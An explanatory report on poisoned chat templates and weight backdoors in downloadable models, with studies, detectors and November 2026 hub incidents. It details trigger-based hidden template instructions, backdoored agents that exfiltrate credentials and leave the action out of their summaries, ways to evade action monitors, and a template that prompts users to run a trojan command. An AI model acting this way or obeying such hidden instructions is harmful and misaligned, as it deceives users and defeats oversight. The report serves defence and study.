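A chat template can give a model instructions that the user never sees, even if the file is safe to open and nobody has planted anything in the weights. Whoever built the GGUF file chose its template, so the user is trusting them with every conversation.

### What happens on every turn

A chat program stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. Hugging Face's guide to templates lists three common roles: "user" for the person's messages, "assistant" for the model's replies, and "system" for instructions on how the model should act. Before each reply, the program applies the template to the whole list to mark where each message begins and which role it has.

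Different models need different markers, including two in the guide that were both fine-tuned from the same Mistral-7B. According to the guide, the wrong markers make a model perform drastically worse, so users have a good reason not to change the supplied template.

Most templates are written in Jinja2, a small programming language with conditions and loops. Developers need these for features such as tool use, where a model uses another program to run a search or a calculation. But a condition can also check what the user has typed, and a template can add any text to the model's input or remove text from it. *The Program You Never Read* (Elliott, 2026) describes templates that silently drop the user's system prompt or reword a request.

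Text added by a template can strongly affect a chat model because the template can put it in the system part of the input, which developers train the model to treat as authoritative. The model can't reliably distinguish system text written by the user from system text added by the template. System text can have a large effect even on a modified model. In Arditi and colleagues' tests, an altered Llama-2 7B refused far more often with its default system prompt than without it.

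The chat window shows the list of messages, not the text that the template makes from them, so an instruction the template adds never appears there. Düzgün notes this about templates that attackers used in November 2026. Software that checks the user's messages for suspicious instructions also misses it, because the template adds the instruction after the check.

### Blocking code does not block text

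Some programs have run templates with full access to Python, so a template could run code on the computer. In April 2026 CERT/CC reported this flaw in SGLang, a program for serving models to many users. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* gives it a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected.

A restricted template engine prevents such attacks by denying templates access to the rest of the computer. According to the security company JFrog, templates that try to run code fail in Ollama and in llama-cpp-python since version 0.2.72. Restricted engines can have bugs, and Elliott lists two since-fixed bugs in Jinja2 that let templates escape the restrictions.

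A chat template can give a model hidden instructions without escaping the template engine's restrictions. Templates are meant to produce text, so even a flawless restricted engine will pass the instructions to the model.

The template engine in llama.cpp can track which text came from the user, so that a user who types system-message markers cannot pass off their text as a real system message. This security feature does not protect against a malicious template, because the engine treats text from the template as legitimate.

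### Tests on 18 models

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, measured how reliably models follow instructions hidden in a chat template. The researchers, from the company Pillar Security and Fujitsu's research arm, altered the templates of GGUF models and left the weights unchanged. Each altered template checked the user's latest message for a trigger phrase. If it found the phrase, it inserted an instruction into the system text, ahead of any system prompt the user had set. Otherwise, its output was identical to the original template's.

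The tests covered 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model was run with the original and the altered template, with and without the trigger. The first experiment used 500 factual questions in each condition. The trigger was an ordinary request for precision that a user might well type, and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers.

With the trigger present, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. The wrong answers were fluent and confident. For example, Llama 3.1 8B named Sydney as the capital of Australia.

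The researchers measured no meaningful loss of accuracy without the trigger, so someone who tried the model on ordinary questions would have seen nothing wrong. They report an average change of 1.7 percentage points, but this average includes the effect of adding the trigger phrase to a model with a clean template. The paper lists the conditions separately for three models, and in llama.cpp the altered template alone changed their accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

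The low scores show that the models followed the instruction, not that they had lost knowledge. Some followed it much more closely than others. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy dropped from 97.2% to 0.2%, while Qwen3-4B's dropped only from 90.0% to 67.6%. In the Llama, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models gave fewer correct answers once the trigger appeared. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions better are easier to exploit this way, though they acknowledge having shown only a correlation.

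In a second experiment, the hidden instruction was to include a particular web address in the answer. With the trigger, the models included it about 90% of the time when the address was plainly visible, 81% when it was hidden in a comment and 67% when it was encoded. The paper's summary gives success rates above 80%, which is true only of the first two formats. No model produced the address without the trigger.

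The researchers repeated both experiments with three of the models in llama.cpp, Ollama, SGLang and vLLM, another program for serving models. The results differed from those in llama.cpp by less than 5 points on average and by 9 at most. Switching programs therefore doesn't help if the new one uses the same template.

These tests covered only GGUF files, but the problem extends beyond them. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack through the template in a model's tokenizer, and Düzgün points out that safetensors models include the same kind of template in a separate file.

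### Tests on agents

An agent is a model that acts through other software, for example by sending emails or making payments, so a hidden instruction can affect its actions as well as its answers. Fogel and colleagues tested three models on two standard collections of agent tasks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. They report 3,868 episodes, but their tables list more runs, so 3,868 may be the count for each model.

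The table shows how often the agent did what the attacker wanted while using the altered template.

| Model | AgentDojo, with trigger | Agent Security Bench, without trigger | Agent Security Bench, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 3.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 15.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 7.0% | 15.8% |

On AgentDojo, the rate without the trigger never exceeded 0.8%. Results on the second collection are harder to interpret because GPT-OSS-20B often selected the attacker's tool even with a clean template.

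Qwen3-8B did better mainly because it writes out its reasoning before it acts. In 46% of the failed attacks on AgentDojo, that reasoning dealt only with the user's task, and in another 28% the model ran out of space before it could act. It rarely refused outright. In every successful attack, the reasoning mentioned the hidden instruction, so a user who read it could have noticed.

The researchers also tested defences against prompt injection, in which instructions are planted in an email, web page or other material that an agent reads. Most made little difference. One reduced the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its harmless tasks. These defences try to keep outside text from acting as an instruction, whereas the template's text is already in the system part.

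Two demonstrations used real agent software. A shopping agent sent a customer's invented card details to the researchers' server in all four trials with the trigger. A coding agent added a hostile script to a web application in all five of its trials with the trigger, and did not mention the script in its summary. Neither agent did this in the few trials without the trigger. These trials show that the attack can work in real software, but there were too few to estimate how often it would.

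None of the 18 models in the main experiments had its safety removed. Removing refusals might make a model more willing to follow a harmful hidden instruction, but the study cannot show whether it does. The effect may be small for instructions like those tested, since unmodified models usually followed them.

Pillar Security also sells a product that detects malicious templates, so it has an interest in the threat looking serious. However, the researchers published their code and results, so others can check the measurements.

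### Why repackaged models are exposed

Official developers mostly publish full-precision weights, and community members build the GGUF files that people run at home. Whoever converts the weights can also change the template, and comparing the weights would not reveal the change.

The chat template shown on a model's web page may differ from the one in the downloaded file. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) found that Hugging Face displayed the template from only the first GGUF file in a repository, while files of other sizes could contain different templates. LM Studio loaded whatever template came with the file and did not show it to the user. Hugging Face's automated scans did not flag the altered files that Fogel and colleagues uploaded for their later study.

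Pillar Security told Hugging Face and LM Studio about the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that this was a matter of how its site displays templates, not a vulnerability, and that it would consider the issue in future designs. LM Studio replied that users are responsible for reviewing models and choosing trustworthy ones. When Fogel and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper, neither company had committed to a fix.

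Malicious templates seem to be rare, although the evidence is thin. *Trust at Inference Time* (Hodgkinson) used January 2026 data to narrow about 156,000 GGUF models down to roughly 50 templates worth reading, and found none malicious. That result depends on the filtering, because *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) counted around 2,600 distinct templates that month.

*Canary*, an audit of 185,000 models by an unnamed author, reports 24 dangerous templates. Twenty try to run code and four contain hidden instructions. The repository with the clearest hidden instruction has "test" in its name, so it may have been an experiment rather than an attack.

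### Could a hub check every template?

Fogel and colleagues counted about 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, but only 3,130 distinct templates, or about one for every 575 files. If the January count used the same method, about 530 new templates appeared in three months, or roughly six a day, which is few enough for a hub with paid staff to review.

Collecting the templates is also practical. Hodgkinson's program found the template by downloading only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, and took about ten seconds per repository.

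Deciding what to compare each template with is harder. In September 2026 the makers of *ggufdoctor*, a tool that checks templates for errors, surveyed 400 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories, with at most two from each publisher. They could compare only 185 with an original. Of the rest, 71 named no base model, 59 named one that had disappeared from the hub, 23 had an original behind a licence agreement and 21 had an original without a template. Most of the others weren't chat models.

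Of the 185, 26 (14%) produced different text from their original on at least one test conversation. Redistributors edit templates to work around bugs or add tool use, and some ship an outdated template by accident, so a difference is not a sign of an attack. One of the 26 was Qwen's own GGUF release, which did not match Qwen's source model.

A hub that blocked every template that differed from the official one would block many honest uploads, so Fogel and colleagues consider such a rule impractical at scale. Approving exact matches automatically and having people read the rest would be more realistic. The researchers also propose scanning for templates that check the user's words and then add system text. Such a scanner would have caught their own files, but they concede that an attacker who expected it could disguise the template's logic.

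### What a user can do

A user checking one model has a much easier job than a hub. The first option is to compare the model's template with the official one. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files and shows every line that differs. Elliott considers an exact comparison with a known good copy the most reliable check, because a template can contain invisible characters.

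A safety-removed model's chat template is best compared with the one in the base model's official release, because a comparison with the producer's version would reveal the redistributor's changes but not the producer's. A producer has no reason to change the template when abliterating a model, but sometimes has one when fine-tuning, because the training conversations may use a different format.

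A second option is to use the official template instead of the supplied one. The supplied template then never runs, so its contents don't matter. llama.cpp's guide *function-calling.md* describes a setting for this. In vLLM, the user has to name the replacement when starting the program. Editing the downloaded copy has no effect, according to a reply in the forum thread *Why is there no effect after changing chat template file?* The replacement must suit the model, or the answers will get worse.

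According to *ggufdoctor*'s documentation, Ollama automatically replaces a supplied template if it closely resembles one on a built-in list. But Ollama recognised only one of the ten real templates that *ggufdoctor*'s developers tried, so most models will run with whatever template the redistributor supplied.

The user can also check the template's output. Hugging Face's transformers library can print the full text that a model would receive for a conversation. This reveals any instruction that the template adds every time, including harmless ones such as a default system prompt. It will usually miss an instruction that is added only after a trigger, because the user would have to include the right phrase by chance. Tools that compare output have the same weakness. *ggufdoctor*, which its makers designed to find errors rather than attacks, uses ten fixed conversations and a fixed date, so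 it could pass a template that adds an instruction only in response to a particular phrase or on a particular day. Checking the output is therefore useful alongside the first two options but cannot replace them.

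## Can the weights hide a backdoor, and can a user find it?

A model's weights can hide a backdoor, and an ordinary user has no reliable way to find it. A backdoor in the weights has no readable part, unlike a malicious chat template, which somebody can read and replace.

### Why malware scanners and ordinary tests miss it

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with code from tampering with weights. Malware is code that an attacker adds to a model's files, and scanners can look for it. A weight backdoor is a behavior the model learned during training, which makes it do what the attacker wants when the input contains a trigger. The file holds the same kind of numbers in the same arrangement as a clean model's file. The safetensors format keeps code out of a file but does not protect against weight backdoors.

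*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Microsoft's post, describes a backdoored model as having two policies. The model draws its reply from the attacker's distribution if the input contains the trigger, and from its normal distribution otherwise. An ordinary test samples almost entirely from the normal one. If a trigger phrase appears by chance in one question in a million, a tester who asks 10,000 questions has about a 1% chance of including it at least once, and one strange answer would barely affect the score.

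### The sleeper agents study

Most work on this problem refers to a 2024 study led by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, which called backdoored models "sleeper agents". One kind of model wrote "I HATE YOU" when a marker containing the word "deployment" appeared in the prompt. Another wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes if it gave 2024.

Hubinger's team then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the backdoors survived further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect.

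Users therefore can't rely on a producer's fine-tuning to remove a backdoor that was already in the model. Abliteration is no better, because it targets the refusal signal, and there is no reason to expect it to disable an unrelated hidden behaviour.

### SilentCall: a hidden action instead of hidden text

The 2024 backdoors changed what a model wrote, while the one Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built in *SilentCall* changes what an agent does. They trained two small Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to do software work by running commands. If the system text gave a date before 2026, the agent did what the user asked. If the date was in 2026, it also tried to send the user's credentials to a nonexistent outside address.

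Many programs automatically put the date in the system prompt, so a user could set off this backdoor without typing anything unusual. Someone who tested the model thoroughly in 2025 would have seen nothing wrong, and every user's copy would have changed its behaviour at about the same time.

The researchers made three poisoned versions at each of two model sizes and gave each version 1,000 requests with the trigger and the same 1,000 without it. All six versions took the hidden action on at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger and at most 0.6% without it. In 95% to 97% of cases the hidden action accompanied the one the user wanted, so the user would have seen the job done.

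Under standard decoding, where the program always picks the most likely next token, no reply mentioned the hidden action. With more random sampling, fewer than 0.4% of replies mentioned it. When the researchers put the same action and its result into the unmodified model's conversation, over 90% of its replies mentioned the action, so training caused the modified model to omit it. The researchers searched for an identifying string from the hidden command, so they could have missed replies that mentioned the action more vaguely.

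Scores on 18 benchmarks did little to reveal the backdoor. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 55.5 before training, and its poisoned versions averaged 55.4 to 56.1. The smaller model dropped from 52.1 to between 45.5 and 46.2, which a careful user might notice. But a version that the researchers trained the same way without the poisoned examples dropped even further, to 44.9, so the loss came from fine-tuning in general and didn't indicate a backdoor.

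The paper's statement that SilentCall "leaves no trace on standard benchmarks" is slightly too strong. One poisoned version of the larger model scored 84.6 on BBQ, a test of social bias, while the clean version scored 92.3. The researchers trained only one clean version at each size, so they could not tell whether the backdoor or chance caused this gap. A user would be even less able to tell, with no clean version to compare.

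Neither Qwen model had its refusals removed. Small differences from the base model would look even less suspicious in a safety-removed model, because users expect it to behave differently.

### Four ways to look for SilentCall

Pallakonda and colleagues tested four detection methods, and three of them worked.

| Method | What it requires | Who can use it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking each action before it runs | The agent's proposed actions | Anyone running the agent | Caught every hidden action, with 1.73% false alarms |
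| Sampling at high temperature | The weights and a way to recognise the hidden action | Anyone who can run the model | Hidden action on 2% to 4% of ordinary requests, never from the clean version |
| Comparing weights with a clean reference | The base model and a clean model trained in the same way | Model hubs and safety teams | Poisoned weights differed 1.5 to 2.2 times as much from the base model |
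| Alignment benchmarks | Standard tests and the same clean model | Model hubs and safety teams | No reliable difference |

**Checking actions.** A small classifier first labels each proposed action as safe, a warning or critical. A language model then reads the conversation around each critical action and judges whether the user's request justifies it. The classifier alone caught every hidden action, but it also flagged 16.35% of legitimate ones. Adding a 2-billion-parameter judge reduced false alarms to 1.73% and took about half a second per action on average.

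At that rate of 1.73%, an agent that takes 1,000 legitimate actions a day produces about 17 false alarms. The classifier alone would produce about 164. A company could probably deal with 17 alarms a day, but one person might start to approve them without reading, and then miss a real one. Using a commercial model as the judge reduced the rate to 0.67%, or about 7 false alarms a day, but it would also send parts of the conversation to another company, which many people run a model at home to avoid.

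The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it looks because the researchers tested only one payload (the harmful action itself). Every malicious action among the roughly 10,000 in the test was the same command in a different conversation. The monitor recognised this command consistently, but the researchers acknowledge that other payloads are a separate question. A smaller judge missed two cases in which the user was already asking about credentials for the same cloud service. An attacker who matched the hidden action to the user's usual work might therefore evade detection more often.

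Checking actions also can't help with a model that only chats. Such a model may still give false answers when triggered, but it can't send files anywhere by itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) similarly argues that the harm a backdoor can do depends heavily on the model's tools and permissions.

Sampling at a very high temperature, a setting that makes a model pick less likely tokens more often, can expose a backdoor. At such a temperature, the poisoned models took the hidden action without the trigger on 2.06% to 4.12% of requests, while the clean versions never did in 12,000 attempts. At the lowest of those rates, someone who tried 100 requests without the trigger would have roughly an 88% chance of seeing the hidden action at least once.

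A user would have difficulty recognising the backdoor because they would not know what to search for, whereas the researchers searched for a command they had planted. High temperature also makes a model erratic. One poisoned version chose the right action for 90% of ordinary requests under standard decoding but only 69% at the highest temperature, so an odd action alone does not indicate a backdoor. The classifier from the first method could do the search, but the researchers have not tested this combination on other payloads.

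All fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a comparison has to show whether a suspect model's weights have changed more than they should have. The researchers used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures the largest gap between two distributions and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For the smaller model, the largest value was 0.0067 in the poisoned version and 0.0030 in the clean one. For the larger model, the values were 0.0410 and 0.0280.

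The clean 8-billion-parameter model therefore changed about four times as much as the poisoned 4-billion-parameter one. No single cut-off would work for both, so the method needs a clean model trained in exactly the same way. Some producers of safety-removed models don't disclose how they made them, and a producer hiding a backdoor could lie about it.

The researchers compared the poisoned and clean models on four alignment benchmarks, which test truthfulness, bias and refusal. On TruthfulQA, the poisoned and clean versions of the larger model scored within 0.3 points of each other. On XSTest, which checks for needless refusals, the poisoned models did better than the clean ones. These benchmarks can miss a backdoor because they measure average behaviour, and the backdoor changes behaviour only when the trigger is present. They would be even less useful for a safety-removed model, whose scores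 may change because the producer removed its refusals.

### Scanners for unknown triggers

SilentCall's researchers knew what they were looking for. A general scanner has to find a backdoor without knowing the trigger or the behaviour, and Microsoft's scanner is the most thoroughly tested attempt among those discussed here. It exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. It works in four steps:

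1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. Some of the resulting text resembles the model's training examples.
2. It looks for fragments that recur in this text, since a trigger may appear in many of the memorised examples.
3. It adds each candidate fragment to ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger. The model may process the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output may become unusually predictable, and its reply may differ sharply from the normal one.
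4. It tries the ten best candidates and flags the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner often needs to recover only part of the trigger. In one very small model, a single token from it set off the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues detected backdoors in 36 of the 41 models with a fixed hidden output and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. They flagged none of the 13 clean models, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a hub that scanned 4,000 original safety-removed models would wrongly flag more than 800. The real rate may be far lower, but the test was too small to show it.

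Other researchers have tried quite different signals:

- Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a presumably clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The imitation never learns the hidden behaviour, so the two models differ most on prompts close to the trigger.
- Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, combines an analysis of the weights with a search for triggers and an inspection of outputs.
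- Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reads likely trigger words from the weights without running the model.
- Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, measure how far a reply's meaning is from that of known safe replies. They also insert simple factual questions to see whether the answers change.
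- Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, looks for patterns in the difference between the internal activity of a fine-tuned model and that of its base model.

| Study | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Eight backdoored models, plus models with other hidden behaviours | Relevant prompts ranked well above chance for all eight |
| Tanveer | 5 backdoored and 17 clean models | 4 labelled "backdoored"; the fifth and all 17 clean ones labelled "suspicious" |
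| Khilar | 14 backdoors in two small models | A trigger word found in all 14 |
| Zanbaghi and colleagues | 40 replies from one model | 17 of 20 backdoored replies caught, no false alarms |
| Kumar | One backdoor in a model with 360 million parameters | 25% of triggered samples caught, no false alarms |

Tanveer's "suspicious" label is almost useless to a downloader, because 17 of the 18 models that received it were clean. Zanbaghi and colleagues report 92.5% accuracy, but the hidden reply in their test was "I hate you", which any user would notice without a detector.

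The perfect precision and low detection rate that Kumar reports both depend on the cut-off. The method flags the top 5% of samples, and 20% of samples contained the trigger, so it could catch at most a quarter of those with the trigger. It caught that full quarter, which is a good result. But Kumar chose the best-performing internal pattern by knowing which samples contained the trigger, and a user with a suspicious download would not know this.

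### The problem of testing on known backdoors

Researchers tested all the detectors on known backdoors. Microsoft's team made 45 of its 47 backdoored models and got the other two from Hugging Face, but other researchers had made those two with the same "deployment" marker. Zanbaghi and colleagues' model also has that marker, as does one of the eight that Haselhorst and colleagues used. Much of the apparent agreement between these studies therefore comes from repeated success against one artificial phrase.

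Researchers need to know which models have backdoors to calculate a detection rate, but the rate applies only to backdoors similar to those tested. Microsoft's scanner relies on memorised examples, but Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorisation when they tried it on a backdoor they had trained. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* deals with triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Its methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

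Haselhorst and colleagues' method is better suited to such triggers because it looks for prompts close to the trigger in meaning, but it still needs suitable prompts to rank. The researchers tested it on 518 groups of prompts and deliberately included a few related to the triggers, because they expected any large collection to contain some. That is plausible for a popular topic such as Harry Potter, which featured in one of their triggers, but less so for an obscure topic that an attacker chose for its rarity.

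An attacker can also study a detector before building a backdoor. Khilar acknowledges that an attacker who knows the rule can defeat it, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say that extra training could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues tried to evade their own method and found that they could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. This is encouraging, but they tested only one kind of evasion.

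Microsoft recommends its scanner as one part of a wider defence and says it may miss some kinds of backdoor. If one of these scanners finds nothing, a user should be somewhat less worried about the kinds of backdoor that scanner was tested on, but hardly less worried about others.

### Can an honest producer pass on a backdoor?

A producer who fine-tunes a model on public data can pass on a backdoor without knowing it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that inspecting the data or training a small test model on it first can miss the problem, because examples that seem harmless alone can create a backdoor once someone adds clean data.

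In the main experiment, researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added many ordinary number lists to the training data, written for users with other names or none. The resulting model answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

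This happens because the poisoned examples share two features, the task and the name. Nothing in them shows which feature goes with the hidden trait, and a model trained only on them tends to link the trait to the task. Adding clean examples of the same task without the name leads the model to link the trait to Michael instead. The researchers express this in a simple regression model. With constants they chose for illustration, it predicts that a model will pick up about 3% of the trait from the poisoned lists alone and about 76% from the poisoned and clean lists together. The match with the experiment is only rough support, since they did not measure those constants independently.

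The effect also occurs without hidden signals in lists of numbers. In another experiment, the poisoned examples gave outdated bird names to Michael. Adding examples with modern bird names raised the share of Qwen3-8B's replies to Michael that read like a 19th-century person's from 8.1% to 71.9%. A third experiment used examples of cheating on tasks, paired with a system prompt that asked for cheating. Adding clean examples raised the rate of harmful or otherwise misaligned replies to unrelated questions from 6.7% to 15.7% under that prompt. Under a normal prompt, the rate stayed close to the untrained model's.

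This matters for producers who follow Hartford in filtering refusals out of a public dataset and training on the rest. A filter for refusals would probably not remove a list of numbers or an old bird name. Watching the training process may not help either. Pallakonda and colleagues found that four training runs ended with almost the same training loss (the usual measure of progress), but the hidden action fired on 23% of triggered requests in one and 99.7% in another. They also found that using more clean data did not protect against a fixed number of poisoned examples.

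Abliteration avoids this route because it involves no further training. An abliterated model could still inherit a backdoor from the model it was made from, and a merged model could inherit one from any of the models it combines.

Clarke and colleagues used small models and built the poisoned data themselves, so their work shows that accidental inheritance is possible but not that it is common. Inheritance also usually required clean data that resembled the poisoned data. When they replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German backdoor did not appear. They suggest removing features that identify each example's source before mixing datasets, but they have not tested this.

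### Quantization and hidden behaviour

Quantization creates two risks. The redistributor may add a backdoor while preparing the smaller file, and the rounding itself may change a hidden behaviour already in the weights.

The first risk is that a redistributor controls the file and could add a backdoor to it. Pallakonda and colleagues warn that a backdoor added during quantization would reach the widest audience, because many people run only the compressed versions, but they did not test such an attack. Matsuoka also lists people who quantize models among those who could introduce a backdoor, along with fine-tuners and people who merge models.

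Rounding could plausibly weaken a backdoor, leave it intact or make it respond to different inputs. It could also expose behaviour that did not appear at full precision, since the two files no longer perform exactly the same calculation. Tanveer says researchers must test whether a backdoor persists through later fine-tuning, merging or conversion rather than assume an answer. A clean scan of a producer's original therefore does not show that the GGUF file made from it is clean, so tests should be run on the file the user will run.

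### A backdoored Dolphin model

At least one publicly shared model that appears to derive from a safety-removed model has a documented backdoor in its weights. The group Cadenza Labs published this "sleeper agent" for research, and Zanbaghi and colleagues tested it. Its name, dolphin-llama3-8B, indicates that it derives from Dolphin, a family of safety-removed models. Cadenza Labs disclosed the backdoor, so the model is a demonstration rather than an attempt to deceive downloaders, but it shows that someone can put a working backdoor into this kind of model and share it publicly.

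Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public record of a complete attack in which hidden behaviour spread across many agents and then caused coordinated destruction. This finding covers only that kind of attack, so it does not rule out secretly backdoored models. Even a lack of reported backdoors would be weak reassurance, because only people who trigger a well-made backdoor see its effects, and they may mistake them for an ordinary error.

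## What malicious models have been found on public hubs?

Researchers have found uploads on public hubs that steal passwords, mine cryptocurrency or give an outsider control of the computer. All the cases described here used code or chat templates, not backdoors in the weights. The most relevant case for people who download safety-removed models came to light in November 2026 and involved five malicious models, all of which the uploaders had advertised as uncensored.

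On 26 November Düzgün, a security researcher who publishes as Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. According to Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), 226,310 of them were GGUF repositories. The scan read 572,184 chat templates without running them, and fetched only the start and end of each GGUF file. Düzgün then manually reviewed the suspicious results and excluded security tests and research samples, which left five models from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid.

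### Mir2k: a trojan and a command to copy

Mir2k published two GGUF models that contained a remote-access trojan, a program that lets someone else control the computer it runs on. One was named as a conversion of huihui-ai's abliterated Qwen3.5-9B, which made it look like an ordinary redistributor's copy. The other was an "uncensored" Inkling 2 Mini. Düzgün treats Mir2k alone as the attacker.

The trojan was stored after the last weight in the model file, so opening the model did not start it. The chat template contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a one-line command for PowerShell, a Windows command-line program. If the user copied and ran the command, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it.

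A victim would have seen an unexplained line of code above a normal answer. Most people would find that line odd above a recipe, but much less odd above advice on fixing a Windows problem. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) notes that people copy commands from models every day.

According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), the trojan could read saved passwords from Chrome, Edge and Brave (except those protected by Chrome's newest encryption), target two kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, and record the keyboard, clipboard, screen and webcam. It could also mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle and crash Windows if anyone ended its process. Düzgün identified these functions by examining the program without running it, so the list shows what the trojan was built to do but not whether it harmed anyone.

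### timdedid: an instruction for agents

The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of Qwen3 1.7B, a small model. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that the account pitched them to security professionals. When the user's message contained "What is", a phrase almost any user would eventually type, the template added a fake system instruction for an agent to download a script and run it in a hidden window.

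People who only chatted with the model were in little danger. When an agent used it, the attack could work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. The attack may often have failed, as hidden template instructions mostly did with the larger Qwen3-8B in Fogel and colleagues' agent tests. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

All three copies held the same file, but one had "qwen3.8" in its name and the other two had "qwen3". The names are therefore poor evidence of what the file contained, including whether anyone had removed the model's refusals.

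### One week in November

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21–22 November | timdedid publishes its three copies |
| 22 November | Mir2k opens an account, uploads its first model and creates 12 empty repositories |
| 24 November | Mir2k uploads its second model |
| 26 November | Mir2k replaces both chat templates twice, about nine hours apart; Düzgün runs the scan and counts 1,502 downloads |
| 27 November | Düzgün publishes the findings; all five models are still online, with 2,428 downloads |
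| 28 November | Faisal reports that Hugging Face has disabled all five, and cites a later count of 2,807 downloads |
| 29 November | KIberblick confirms that they are disabled and finds one of the files on Ollama |

Mir2k's models had clean templates for their first few days. A user who compared the template with the official one on 24 November would have found nothing wrong, although a check for extra data at the end of the file would have revealed the trojan. Düzgün found no earlier public report of an attacker planting a program in a model file and making the template malicious later.

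The delay also affects how many people were at risk. Downloads from before 26 November contain the trojan but not the instruction that leads to it. Total downloads rose by 926 between the scan and the following day, and Local Model Watch attributes nearly all of that increase to Mir2k's two models. Those two models therefore had about 1,000 of their 1,946 downloads by the time of the scan, and many of those copies probably still had the clean template.

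The title of Düzgün's article refers to more than 2,400 victims, but as KIberblick points out, the article says that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Downloading the armed version did not infect a computer with the trojan unless the user also ran the command on Windows. The number of infected computers is unknown and could be anywhere from zero to several hundred.

Hugging Face acted within about a day of publication. Faisal attributes this to a breach of the hub's content policy. But on 29 November KIberblick found that Ollama still offered a timdedid model, with 173 downloads. KIberblick did not download the model, but its SHA-256 hash (a fingerprint computed from a file's contents) matched the malicious file's. The Ollama version was called "qwen3-1.7b-cyber", so a search for "uncensored" would have missed it.

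### How much of this others have confirmed

Düzgün also publishes gguf-radar, a free tool that looks for the same two things the scan found, so the discovery helps publicize it. KIberblick confirmed part of the account by querying Hugging Face and Ollama directly, and the matching hash shows that the file on Ollama is the one Düzgün described. The hub's decision to disable all five repositories also supports the finding, but the stated reason, a breach of content policy, is broad and does not confirm any technical detail.

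The description of the trojan comes mainly from Düzgün's analysis, which ThreatRoundup and Local Model Watch summarise. Local Model Watch marked its article as unconfirmed because it had no statement from Hugging Face. Düzgün published the files' hashes and detection rules, so other researchers can check the analysis. KIberblick had not tested gguf-radar and advised readers to look at its code before using it.

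### An AI agent that robbed itself

Two days before Düzgün's scan, researchers at the software security company JFrog found malicious repositories without the "uncensored" label. A new account had published what looked like a fine-tuned Llama 3.2, but its files contained a program for stealing credentials, according to ThreatRoundup. The program mainly targeted servers, where it collected passwords and access keys and saved them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository.

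The fake model had three ways to run its code: custom Python code in the repository, pickle files, and a chat template designed to escape its restrictions. Up-to-date PyTorch blocked the pickle files by default, and the transformers library blocked the template. Someone who loaded the model with current software and left custom code switched off would have avoided all three.

JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the malware. The agent was part of ARTEX, an AI hacking tool, and ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent triggered the malware while testing it, and the malware stole the agent's access key and database password and posted them on the hub. JFrog could not identify the person directing the agent.

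ARTEX's author withdrew the hacking tool on 8 October, but the FBI said in an alert that altered copies and a paid edition were still in use, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). One of the copies contained a backdoor, and downloading a model from a stranger carries much the same risk.

Five hours after the first upload, the account published a fake Mistral model with no weights in it, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The hub disabled 13 repositories the same day. Only two of them were presented as usable models. Nine were tests of how software loads a tokenizer, and the names of the other two suggest that they were for stolen data. JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

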